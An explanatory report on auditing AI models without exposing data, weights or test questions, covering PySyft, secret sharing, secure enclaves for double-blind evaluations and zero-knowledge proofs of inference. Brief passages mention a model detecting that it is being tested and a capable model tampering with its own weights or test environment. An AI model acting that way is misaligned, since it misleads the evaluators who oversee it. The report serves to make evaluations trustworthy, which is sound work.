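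Under differential privacy, learning this way uses up the privacy budget. Outliers are a particular problem because the noise added to a total must be large enough to hide the most that any one person could contribute, so the auditor has to cap each contribution. If nobody in the mock data viewed more than 50 posts, the auditor might set the cap at 50 and undercount the heaviest users in the real data. A cap of 5,000 would avoid this but add 100 times as much noise. The owner could reduce the problem by making the mock data more realistic, though mock data that copies the real data too closely could reveal something about users.

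### Twitter

Twitter had hoped to go further by letting outsiders work on the same data as its own analysts, as it explained in *investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*. A case study in a United Nations guide, summarised in OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*, describes the aim as allowing outsiders to reproduce Twitter's internal findings. This would have been a useful test of whether people who couldn't see the data reached the same conclusions as people who could.

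Twitter laid off its entire algorithmic transparency team in November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought the company, as ForkLog and other outlets reported. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the 2023 phase of the Christchurch initiative, but OpenMined's case study lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The layoffs probably ended the plan. PySyft could not have prevented this, because Twitter owned the server and the data.

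### Checking the log and the answer

A cooperative owner can still mislead an auditor by supplying an incomplete log. The pilots used OpenMined's simplest setup, in which the auditor has to trust that the data is genuine. The auditor also gets the answer from a server that the owner controls, and in the tutorial the owner puts the result there by hand. An office that wanted to hide 1,140 wrong deadlines could delete the conversations or type in a smaller number.

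Software can prevent part of this. When the office uploads its log, it could publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. Later computations would have to use a file that matches the hash. A secure enclave can provide evidence that the approved code ran on that file and produced the answer. OpenMined has since tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

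A hash can't show that the log was complete when the office hashed it, but the charity could check this against its own records. Suppose 40 clients each give the charity a copy of one chatbot conversation and agree to let it look for that conversation in the log. If the office had deleted a random 10% of all conversations before publishing the hash, the chance that all 40 would still be there is only 1.5% ($0.9^{40}$). If it had deleted only the conversations with wrong deadlines, the charity would notice as long as at least one of the 40 conversations contained a wrong deadline. The charity should reveal which conversations it holds only after the office has published the hash, or the office could restore those and leave out the rest.

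### Combining data from several owners

One owner's data may not be enough. Twelve counties might use the same chatbot, and each might be willing to count its wrong deadlines but not to let anyone else see its figure. They could use secret sharing, in which each county splits its count $x$ into three random-looking numbers:

$$x\equiv x_1+x_2+x_3 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The method is easier to follow with 1,000 in place of $2^{64}$, so that only the last three digits of a sum matter. A county with 12 wrong deadlines could split that number into 417, 890 and 705, whose sum, 2,012, ends in 012, and send one part to each of three separately run computers. Each computer adds up the numbers it receives from all twelve counties, and the last three digits of the three subtotals' sum give the overall count. No single computer receives enough information to reveal a county's figure, but the operators could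 work it out if all three shared their numbers.

Wagh and colleagues tested secret sharing on the average sleep scores of 1,000 simulated participants, and the calculation took about a minute. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots didn't need it because each query used one company's data. Adding up counts is much easier than linking records about the same person. To learn whether claimants who got a wrong deadline later missed their appeals, for example, the charity would have to match the office's log with the tribunal's files, person by person. Secret sharing also can't stop a county from submitting a false count.

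### The US agreement with OpenMined

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and later software to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. One planned use is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, which would require data from real workplaces.

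The announcement sets out a research programme and reports no evaluations. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and recommended practices. Such standards could specify details that PySyft leaves to the owner, such as what a log should contain, how realistic mock data should be and how large a budget an audit of small groups needs. Because the standards would be voluntary, an owner could still refuse an audit.

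## Testing a secret model with secret questions inside a secure enclave

On an ordinary PySyft server, the owner can hide its data from the auditor, but the auditor can't hide much from the owner, who runs the machine and reads the code. This is a problem if the auditor's test questions are private. A secure enclave's hardware hides its contents even from whoever runs the machine. This allows a double-blind evaluation, in which the owner puts in its model, the auditor puts in the questions, and the auditor learns how the model did without seeing the model or revealing the questions to the owner.

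### Why the questions have to stay secret

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model trains on questions that someone later uses to test it. Suppose a safety test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a model would comply with 100 of them. If half the requests leak and the model learns to refuse those, it will comply with only about 50. Its failure rate has halved, but it is no safer when a user asks for something that isn't on the test. If a share $c$ of the questions has leaked, then

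$$f_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,f_{\text{new}}+c\,f_{\text{leaked}},$$

where $f_{\text{new}}$ is the failure rate on questions the model has never seen and $f_{\text{leaked}}$ is the rate on the leaked ones. The auditor wants to know $f_{\text{new}}$ but can't calculate it without knowing which questions leaked.

Contamination seems to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), a technical report on the first double-blind tests of a commercial language model, cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked questions for about half of 31 models. It also cites research showing that contamination inflates scores more when more of the test has leaked and when the model is larger.

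A model's owner can accidentally contaminate a test by storing the auditor's prompts. Even if the owner has promised not to keep them, they could remain in a forgotten backup, and the only sign the auditor sees might be a surprisingly good score the following year.

Auditors therefore may not be able to reuse private questions once they have asked them. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for official tests. A model's owner can study the public prompts, and the private ones are then used to check whether the model has improved more generally. But if the official test runs through an API, the owner receives the private prompts too.

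Alternatively, the tester can run the model. NIST, for example, has announced a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. This hides the questions from the model's owner, but the owner presumably has to trust NIST with the model.

Secrecy also matters when the questions are commercially valuable or dangerous, such as a government's questions about biological weapons. Beers and Toner point out that private auditors could treat their prompts as intellectual property and build a business on them, which is harder if every client gets a copy.

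### How an enclave protects its contents

A cloud company that rents out a computer could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and return a false result. An enclave protects against both risks, using secrets built into the processor.

The manufacturer burns a unique set of secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys. If a signature matches a certified key, the message came from a genuine chip, as long as the secret numbers haven't leaked.

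When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An employee of the cloud company who removed the memory or copied the disk would get only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't help if a program inside the enclave sends the data out, so users also need to know what software is running. The machine measures each layer of software by calculating its hash before running it, starting with the firmware, then the operating system, then the application. If someone changed the operating system to copy every prompt to another computer, its hash would no longer match the expected one.

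The chip signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. Before sending any data, each user checks three things:

- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The report contains a random number that the user has just supplied. This prevents the operator from presenting an old report, made before it changed the software.
- Every hash matches the software the user expects.

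The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and users set up their encrypted connection with that key. Otherwise the operator could show them a genuine report from one machine and send their data to another.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Users can read the published source code, but they also need to know that the running program came from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Not every user has to compile the code, because one honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

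An administrator who could log in remotely could change the program after users had checked the report. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore recommend an operating system without remote login, keyboard, mouse or screen. They also recommend applications that can send out little or nothing.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of software on their processors, because the source code is secret. However, everyone with the same hardware gets the same code, so a cloud company can't install a special version to spy on one customer. The attestation also identifies the version, and users can refuse one that is too old.

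Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat the protection. But a company that knew of an exploitable flaw in the hardware might not need the manufacturer's help. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues acknowledge that earlier secure hardware had several kinds of flaws. Attackers have extracted data left in a processor's internal buffers, caused faults in the chip, and inferred secrets from side effects such as how long a calculation takes.

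An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false attestation that looked genuine, and users would then send their data to an unprotected machine. The company that operates the machines has the best opportunity for any attack that requires physical access, which matters when it also owns the model under test.

### Protecting two users from each other

An enclave keeps the cloud company out, but in an audit it holds both the model owner's code and the auditor's questions. The code has to process the questions to answer them, so it could also copy them.

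A classic cryptography puzzle is a simpler version of this problem. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that accepts both balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave with this program, both check the attestation, and each then enters a balance. Neither needs to trust the other, because both have read all the code.

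The code used in an audit may also be secret. The owner's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal how the owner designed the model, and the auditor's scoring code can reveal what the auditor is looking for. But if each side hides its code, neither can rule out that the other's program contains an instruction to send all the data it can access back to the side that wrote it.

Trask, Messing and colleagues solve this by letting each side redact parts of its code, as long as the redacted parts use only functions on an agreed list. The list might include a function that adds two arrays of numbers in PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library. It would exclude any function that opens a network connection or saves data where someone outside could collect it. A program called syft-restrict checks the redacted parts against the list. The auditor doesn't learn which calculations the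 model performs, or in what order, but knows that none of them can transmit the questions.

Secrets can also leak through the test's result. If the parties agree to release only a percentage with two decimal places, there are 10,001 possible results, which amounts to about 13 bits of information. That is less than two typed characters, so a program written to leak the questions couldn't hide one in the result. Full replies to thousands of prompts can hold far more, and a reply such as "I can't help you forge a prescription for morphine" reveals most of the question. The parties should therefore agree on the size and format of the output and who receives it, as well as on the code.

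### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues propose, PySyft handles the exchange of code and approvals:

1. The owner collects the model's weights and inference code, and the evaluator collects the questions and scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft and other suitable software. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
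3. Each side requests a signed hash of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or questions for practice. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages redacted.
6. Each side reads the other's code, along with proof that the redactions use only permitted functions, and approves it.
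7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

Both sides can veto at step 6, so an owner who dislikes the evaluator's plans can still refuse, just as on an ordinary PySyft server. An owner who rented the enclave can also switch it off halfway through, although the evaluator would notice. The enclave only protects against secret cheating, so an evaluator who expects open obstruction needs a contract or a law.

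### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute rehearsed an early version of this process in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public OpenAI model, as a stand-in for one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a stand-in for a secret test. The three organizations ran the enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) that could work as part of an enclave.

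Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues were more interested in whether two organisations could agree on a computation than in how GPT-2 performed. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%, was spent transferring the files, running the test and returning the results. Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours" once the model and questions were in the enclave. The 28-minute figure comes from the people who ran the trial. Neither figure seems to include the earlier work of setting up servers and opening firewalls.

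The trial protected less than a real audit would require. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole design. Revealing the design was harmless because the model was public, but a company might refuse to reveal the design of its newest model. OpenMined later wrote that the trial had missed the main goal, because neither organisation had used the enclave to protect a real secret.

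The participants also found the process too technical. They wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection, so that users could recognise a trustworthy result without studying certificates.

### The 2026 pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one with prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts.

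| | AVERI's test | Singapore's test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed | A private set designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor, on Google Cloud | A GPU enclave on Google Cloud |
| Who could see the weights | Google | Google |
| Who could see the prompts and replies | AVERI, but not Google | The institute, but not Google |
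| Who graded the replies | AVERI's staff | The technical report doesn't specify |
| Scores in the technical report | None | None |

AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had kept them in reserve, and the companies that wrote them had signed confidentiality agreements. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own report on the pilot, written by Carly Tryens, says that only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies.

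Google DeepMind's and OpenMined's announcements also contain no scores. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts, and it gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Readers learn much about how the test worked but nothing about how safely Gemini answered. That is acceptable in a trial of a method, but it would be a serious omission in an audit, because nobody can hold Google to account for a result they haven't seen.

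The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because MLCommons' medical testing platform, MedPerf, had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave. The 2026 test was new in combining one organisation's secret language model with another's secret questions. Flash-Lite, which the participants describe as "frontier-class", is a small, cheap member of the Gemini family, so testing it put less at risk than testing one of Google's strongest models would have.

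Both pilots gave the evaluators only black-box access. In principle, an enclave could also let the auditor's code examine a model's activations and return only an agreed summary, without the auditor ever holding the weights. The pilots didn't test this arrangement, which would provide some of the deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend. The allow-list would have to prevent the code from hiding the weights in its output.

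Everyone who wrote the technical report worked for an organisation that took part. The first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. The team is frank about the weaknesses of its setup but reports no independent attempt to break it.

### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The pilot didn't fully follow the procedure. Google's inference code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. So AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and the allow-list couldn't cover all of it either. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. In principle, one of the uninspected functions could have copied the prompts to somewhere Google could reach.

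Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine. In the full procedure, each participant verifies the report independently.

The operating system had a similar gap. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the process that produces the hashes from the code. But this process uses private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same code can't produce an identical file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't independently confirm that this version came from the published source code.

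All three gaps meant that AVERI had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Google was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer have no reason to work together against a customer.

The pilot still gave AVERI better protection than an ordinary API, especially against accidents. The prompts didn't pass through the usual systems in readable form, so another team couldn't come across them in a log there. Someone at Google would probably have had to deliberately design a leak to get them. This is a large improvement for an auditor worried mainly about accidental contamination, but it is less reassuring for one who suspects the owner of deliberate fraud.

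Using another company's cloud would remove part of the problem. In the 2024 trial, for example, Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that checked it. But Google would have had to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the enclave to protect them, and its willingness to do so would be a good indication of how much it trusts the technology.

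### Speed, size and paperwork

Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the system runs with less than 5% computing overhead. Their source is a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and they report no measurement from the pilot. The account of the 2024 trial repeats the figure, also without a measurement. At 5%, a ten-hour test would take only half an hour longer. The overhead could differ for other models and for tests that move a lot of data in and out of the GPU, so an auditor should measure it before planning a large run.

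Model size is a bigger technical obstacle. The pilot's machine had one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 such GPUs. All of them would have to work as enclaves and encrypt the data they exchange. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model, even if nobody can read the messages.

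Testing agents this way would be harder still, because an agent that browses the web or runs commands needs connections to other machines, and an enclave protects secrets partly by cutting off such connections. An evaluator could put a practice network inside the enclave, but every program on it would add to the code that both sides have to check.

In the 2024 trial, legal agreements and code review took more time than the computing, and Trask, Messing and colleagues identify them as the main bottleneck. An auditor who wants to test every update of a model can't negotiate a new contract each time. The parties could agree on a standard contract and approve one version of the testing code for repeated use, then review only later changes. Even this would take work, because changing one line alters the hash of the whole program.

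### What a secret score can't tell the public

A double-blind test can hide bad questions. If a private benchmark marks a correct refusal as a failure, the model's owner can't point out the error because it can't see the question. Outsiders can't check whether the questions resemble what users ask, or whether the graders applied the criteria consistently. In AVERI's test, the same organisation held the prompts, saw the replies and graded them, and its staff had also helped to develop the benchmark's criteria. This kept the questions from Google, but it also meant that nobody else could check the grading.

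Some of these problems can be fixed without revealing the test questions. MLCommons' public prompts let outsiders judge the style and difficulty of AILuminate, provided the private prompts are similar. An evaluator could also ask a second organisation to grade a random sample of replies under the same confidentiality rules, and could publish questions it no longer uses. The evaluator should at least report the number of prompts, the failure rate and the margin of error, none of which reveals a question.

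In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results apply beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system or several agents working together. Keeping the questions secret prevents one kind of error, but the model may still behave differently with real users or detect that it is being tested.

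A double-blind score also doesn't show that users get the model AVERI tested. The attestation identifies the software the enclave loaded, but it can't establish that the public product uses the weights Google uploaded, or has the same system prompt and filters as the tested model. If the charity arranged a double-blind test of the model behind the welfare chatbot, the test could miss the wrong appeal deadline, because the mistake might be in the instructions the welfare office added.

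An evaluator could look for obvious substitutions by sending non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API, then comparing the replies with a method such as Model Equality Testing. For stronger evidence, the owner could publish a hash of the audited weights and serve customers from enclaves too. The attestation would have to include the hash of the weights in use, so a customer's software could compare it with the audited one before sending a question. Beers and Toner mention protection against swapping models as a possible future feature of OpenMined's tools. This protection would require the owner to run its whole service on suitable hardware, and any update to the weights would produce a new hash that no audit had covered.

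Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that enclaves could one day also catch a highly capable model tampering with its own weights or test environment. They expect that the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the machine would halt. But the procedure they describe measures software as it loads, so it wouldn't necessarily detect later changes. To guard against a model altering its test partway through, the enclave would have to keep measuring while the test ran, or prevent the model from changing the test files.

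## Proving a claim about a hidden model mathematically

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The owner runs the auditor's test on its own machines and publishes the result with a file that anyone can check. If the owner had used different weights or invented the result, the check would almost certainly fail. An audit of this kind has four steps:

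1. The owner publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The auditor names a test.
3. The owner runs the test and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the result.
4. The auditor, or anyone else, checks the proof against the commitment.

### What the owner commits to and proves

A commitment is like the hash that identifies software in an enclave, except that the owner mixes in a secret random number $s$ before hashing the weights to produce a code $C$. A plain hash would let outsiders confirm a guess about the weights. For example, a competitor who suspected that a "new" model was a renamed open one could hash the open weights and compare. Adding $s$ keeps the weights hidden, and the owner can't later find other weights that produce the same code.

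If $x$ is the test and $y$ the result, the owner proves that it knows weights $W$ and a number $s$ for which

$$\mathrm{Com}(W,s)=C \quad\text{and}\quad F(W,x)=y,$$

where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the commitment procedure and $F$ is the calculation the model performs. An honest owner's proof passes the check, and a false one passes only with negligible probability. The proof is "zero-knowledge" if whoever checks it learns nothing about $W$ beyond what the result reveals.

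Many systems use a method called sumcheck to check billions of calculations without repeating them. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that each entry of a matrix product is a sum.

Suppose the owner claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The owner reports the total of each half, 8 and 9, and the auditor checks that these add up to 17. The auditor then picks a random number $r$, say 10, and the owner combines each entry $a$ in the first half with the matching entry $b$ in the second, using $(1-r)a+rb$. The numbers 3 and 2 become −7, and 5 and 7 become 25. The same formula turns the half-totals 8 and 9 into 18, which is the sum of −7 and 25, so the claim now covers two numbers instead of four. After another round only one number is left, and the auditor checks it against the commitment. Each round halves the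 count, so a claim about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

If the owner falsely claims a total of 18, it has to misreport a half, for example as 8 and 10. With $r=10$, the blended list should then add up to 28, but it actually adds up to 18, so the owner has to lie again in the next round and eventually contradicts the commitment. The lie would go unnoticed only if the auditor picked $r=0$, which has a one in two billion chance if there are two billion possible values of $r$. Real systems choose from far more values. In practice, software derives $r$ from a hash of everything the owner has sent so far, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the owner.

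Sumcheck alone reveals a little about the hidden numbers, so a zero-knowledge system also masks them with random ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system without this masking and estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, an early example of a complete audit. Suppose a photographer suspects that a company trained an image classifier on her pictures. The company commits to its training images and its model's weights, and proves, step by step, that training on those images produced those weights. The photographer then sends a program that compares every training image with hers, and the company returns the answer with a proof. Without the proof of training, the company could commit to a harmless set of images that it had never used.

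The researchers tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. A copyright audit of about 1,000 flower pictures cost $108. Proving the training itself while keeping the model's accuracy within 1% of normal cost at least $282.

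Another audit checked whether the recommender was suppressing a film, by estimating the film's rank from a random sample. To limit the chance of overestimating by more than $\epsilon$ to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. That is 600 for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point, and the proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender a second time to see what a change would do, cost $8,456.

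These prices are now mainly of historical interest, but the design has limits that faster computers won't remove. ZkAudit hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and it doesn't protect against someone tampering with the training data before the company commits to it. The answer also depends on how well the auditor's program works. If the program misses mirrored copies, the company can truthfully prove that the program found none of the photographer's pictures, even if mirrored copies are in the training data.

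### Proofs of fairness

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network, while keeping the model confidential. A proof of fairness may depend on whose cases the owner tests, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that an owner who chooses the test data can forge such a proof. The welfare office could invent 1,000 claimants whom its system treats equally, and the proof would still be valid.

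*OATH* (2024) reduces this risk by involving the model's users. The auditor receives commitments to the users' queries and the answers they got, and the owner must prove that the certified model gave those answers and that they were fair. The number of answers to verify stays almost constant as traffic grows. *OATH* reports running 1,343 times faster than earlier work and handling networks with tens of millions of parameters.

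*FairZK* (2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary figures about the population, without using individual test cases. It proved such a limit for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A model can be fairer than its calculated limit, so a high limit doesn't prove discrimination. OATH covers classifiers that output a score, so neither it nor FairZK's limit could assess the welfare chatbot's sentences directly.

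### Why proofs are expensive

Neural networks normally calculate with fractions that the computer rounds. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so it uses a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers below some prime $p$, with totals starting again from zero at $p$. If $p=7$, then $5+4=2$. The owner first converts the model's numbers to whole numbers, for example by storing 0.153 as 153.

The owner also has to prove that no total has wrapped around when it shouldn't have, because otherwise a false sum could pass as a true one. Solberg's system uses a prime of about two billion, and a single sum in a language model can reach half a billion.

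Even division takes extra work. To prove that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit shows that there is a remainder $r$ with

$$2a+c=2cb+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c.$$

For $17/5\approx 3$, the left side is 39 and the right side is $30+9$, so the remainder of 9 is within the permitted range.

Non-linear functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, are harder still to write as short equations. The owner instead commits to a lookup table of correct inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Solberg's system makes 108 billion lookups to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters.

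The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more memory than the model. Computing the proof takes even longer because most proof systems can't use a graphics processor's fastest circuits, which are built for low-precision arithmetic.

### The largest language models so far

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, several systems had proved inference (the calculation that produces a reply) for models of that size or larger.

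| System | Model | Hides the weights | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 392 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | No | 23 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Yes | 9 seconds | 19 MB |

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to Maverick's weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation to be proved. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's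 *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but it hasn't published its code. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but on a different type, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

Proofs still take far more computing than the replies they verify. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to process the same text. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and the computing at 41 to 50 times that needed to run the same integer model.

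The FlashProve figures also cover less than they seem to, because by default, Solberg explains, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after up to 1,024 tokens of text. Another setting checks the whole reply but accepts tokens that weren't the top choice. Neither setting shows that the provider followed its rule for choosing tokens at random, and a reply the provider cut short passes as a complete one. Solberg developed the rival system, which does check both, but its proofs are larger and don't hide the weights.

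Even so, an audit is now practical for some models. If each of the charity's 2,000 questions and its reply totaled 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about five hours on one GPU to generate the proofs. Checking them would take over nine hours on a processor running 24 threads.

### Proving a random sample

An owner can avoid most of this computing by proving only some of its replies. By the rule of three, proving 300 randomly chosen replies gives about a 95% chance of exposing a substitution that affects 1% of replies, even if the owner sends many millions. If the owner proved one reply in 1,000, using 94 times the normal computing for each, its total computing would rise by about 9%.

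The owner must commit to all its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check, because otherwise it could run the right model only for those. Even with this commitment, 300 proofs would almost certainly miss a substitution that affected only one reply in 100,000.

A checker can also test random parts of the calculation behind a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this for a model with 7 billion parameters. Committing to all the intermediate values takes the owner 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The owner then reveals a few values that the checker picks. But the owner also has to reveal some of the weights, and the check could miss a small change.

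### Proofs compared with enclaves

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | The chip's manufacturer, the hardware and the approved software |
| Extra computing | Roughly 40 to 95 times in the 2026 systems | Under 5%, according to NVIDIA |
| Scale demonstrated | A 400-billion-parameter model, with up to 1,024 tokens of text | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one GPU |
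| Test questions | The owner sees them | The enclave can hide them from the owner |
| Kinds of test | Calculations that someone has rewritten in exact arithmetic | Most programs that both sides approve |

For many auditors, who sees the questions will matter more than the cost. The owner needs a question to compute a proof about it, so an enclave is better for a benchmark that must stay secret. Grading is also easier in an enclave, which can run a second model as the judge. With proofs, either the owner would have to prove the judge's calculations too, or the auditor would have to grade the proved replies separately.

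People who trust neither the model's owner nor the chip's manufacturer can check a proof years later. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends full proofs for occasional audits that need lasting evidence, and enclaves when people are willing to trust the hardware.

Proofs still depend on correct software. FlashProve verifies the security of its method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. That verification doesn't cover the fast program most people would use to check proofs, although the fast program gave the same results as a slower, verified one on every test.

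### Linking the audit to live replies

A proof can show that the committed weights passed an audit, but the owner could still serve customers a different model. Statistical comparisons of replies may reveal a switch, but a proof that live replies came from the committed weights would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic suggests using FlashProve for this, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the company hasn't announced plans to add it to its commercial Claude services.

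The proofs apply to an integer version of the model, but companies normally serve a version that uses rounded fractions. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version's top choices, and none matched at every token. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check. It could serve the integer version instead, but that version may be less accurate. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on MMLU, while the original scored 83.2%, and the two chose different next tokens in about 14% of cases on a set of Wikipedia articles.

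*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking the ordinary version of the model and allowing for rounding errors. The provider records its calculations while it answers, then proves a random sample of them. By default, the method tolerates faults in just under half of the computation, so it should catch a provider that swaps the whole model but might miss one that uses a different model for part of a reply. Stricter settings need more samples and therefore more computation. A proof with 153 samples took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

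Song's design also commits the provider to its hidden system prompt, which a proof about the weights alone doesn't cover. The charity could then tell whether the model was answering claimants under the same instructions the charity had tested.

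## Who grants access and on what terms

Proofs, double-blind tests and PySyft queries all need the model owner's cooperation, and these tools can't force the owner to cooperate. Auditors have secured cooperation through contracts, public pledges that later became contracts and, in a few places, the law. An auditor with none of these can still test a product, but the owner may close the auditor's account or sue.

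| Route | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner and the auditor agree on them | The owner, or donors to the auditor | Usually the auditor, after the owner has removed confidential details |
| Voluntary pledge | The auditor, within limits the owner sets | The owner, or donors to the auditor | Depends on the contract that follows |
| Legal compulsion | Legislators or a regulator | The owner, or taxpayers if a regulator does the work | Whoever the law names |
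| Uninvited research | The auditor | The auditor or its donors | The auditor |

### What companies offer by contract

According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its member AI companies use outside assessors for three purposes. Some assessors confirm the company's own tests by repeating them or reviewing their design. Others use their own methods to check a safety claim, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Companies also bring in outsiders when their staff lack expertise or time. This last use isn't really auditing, because a biologist who writes a test for the company is helping with its internal assessment, which somebody else still has to check.

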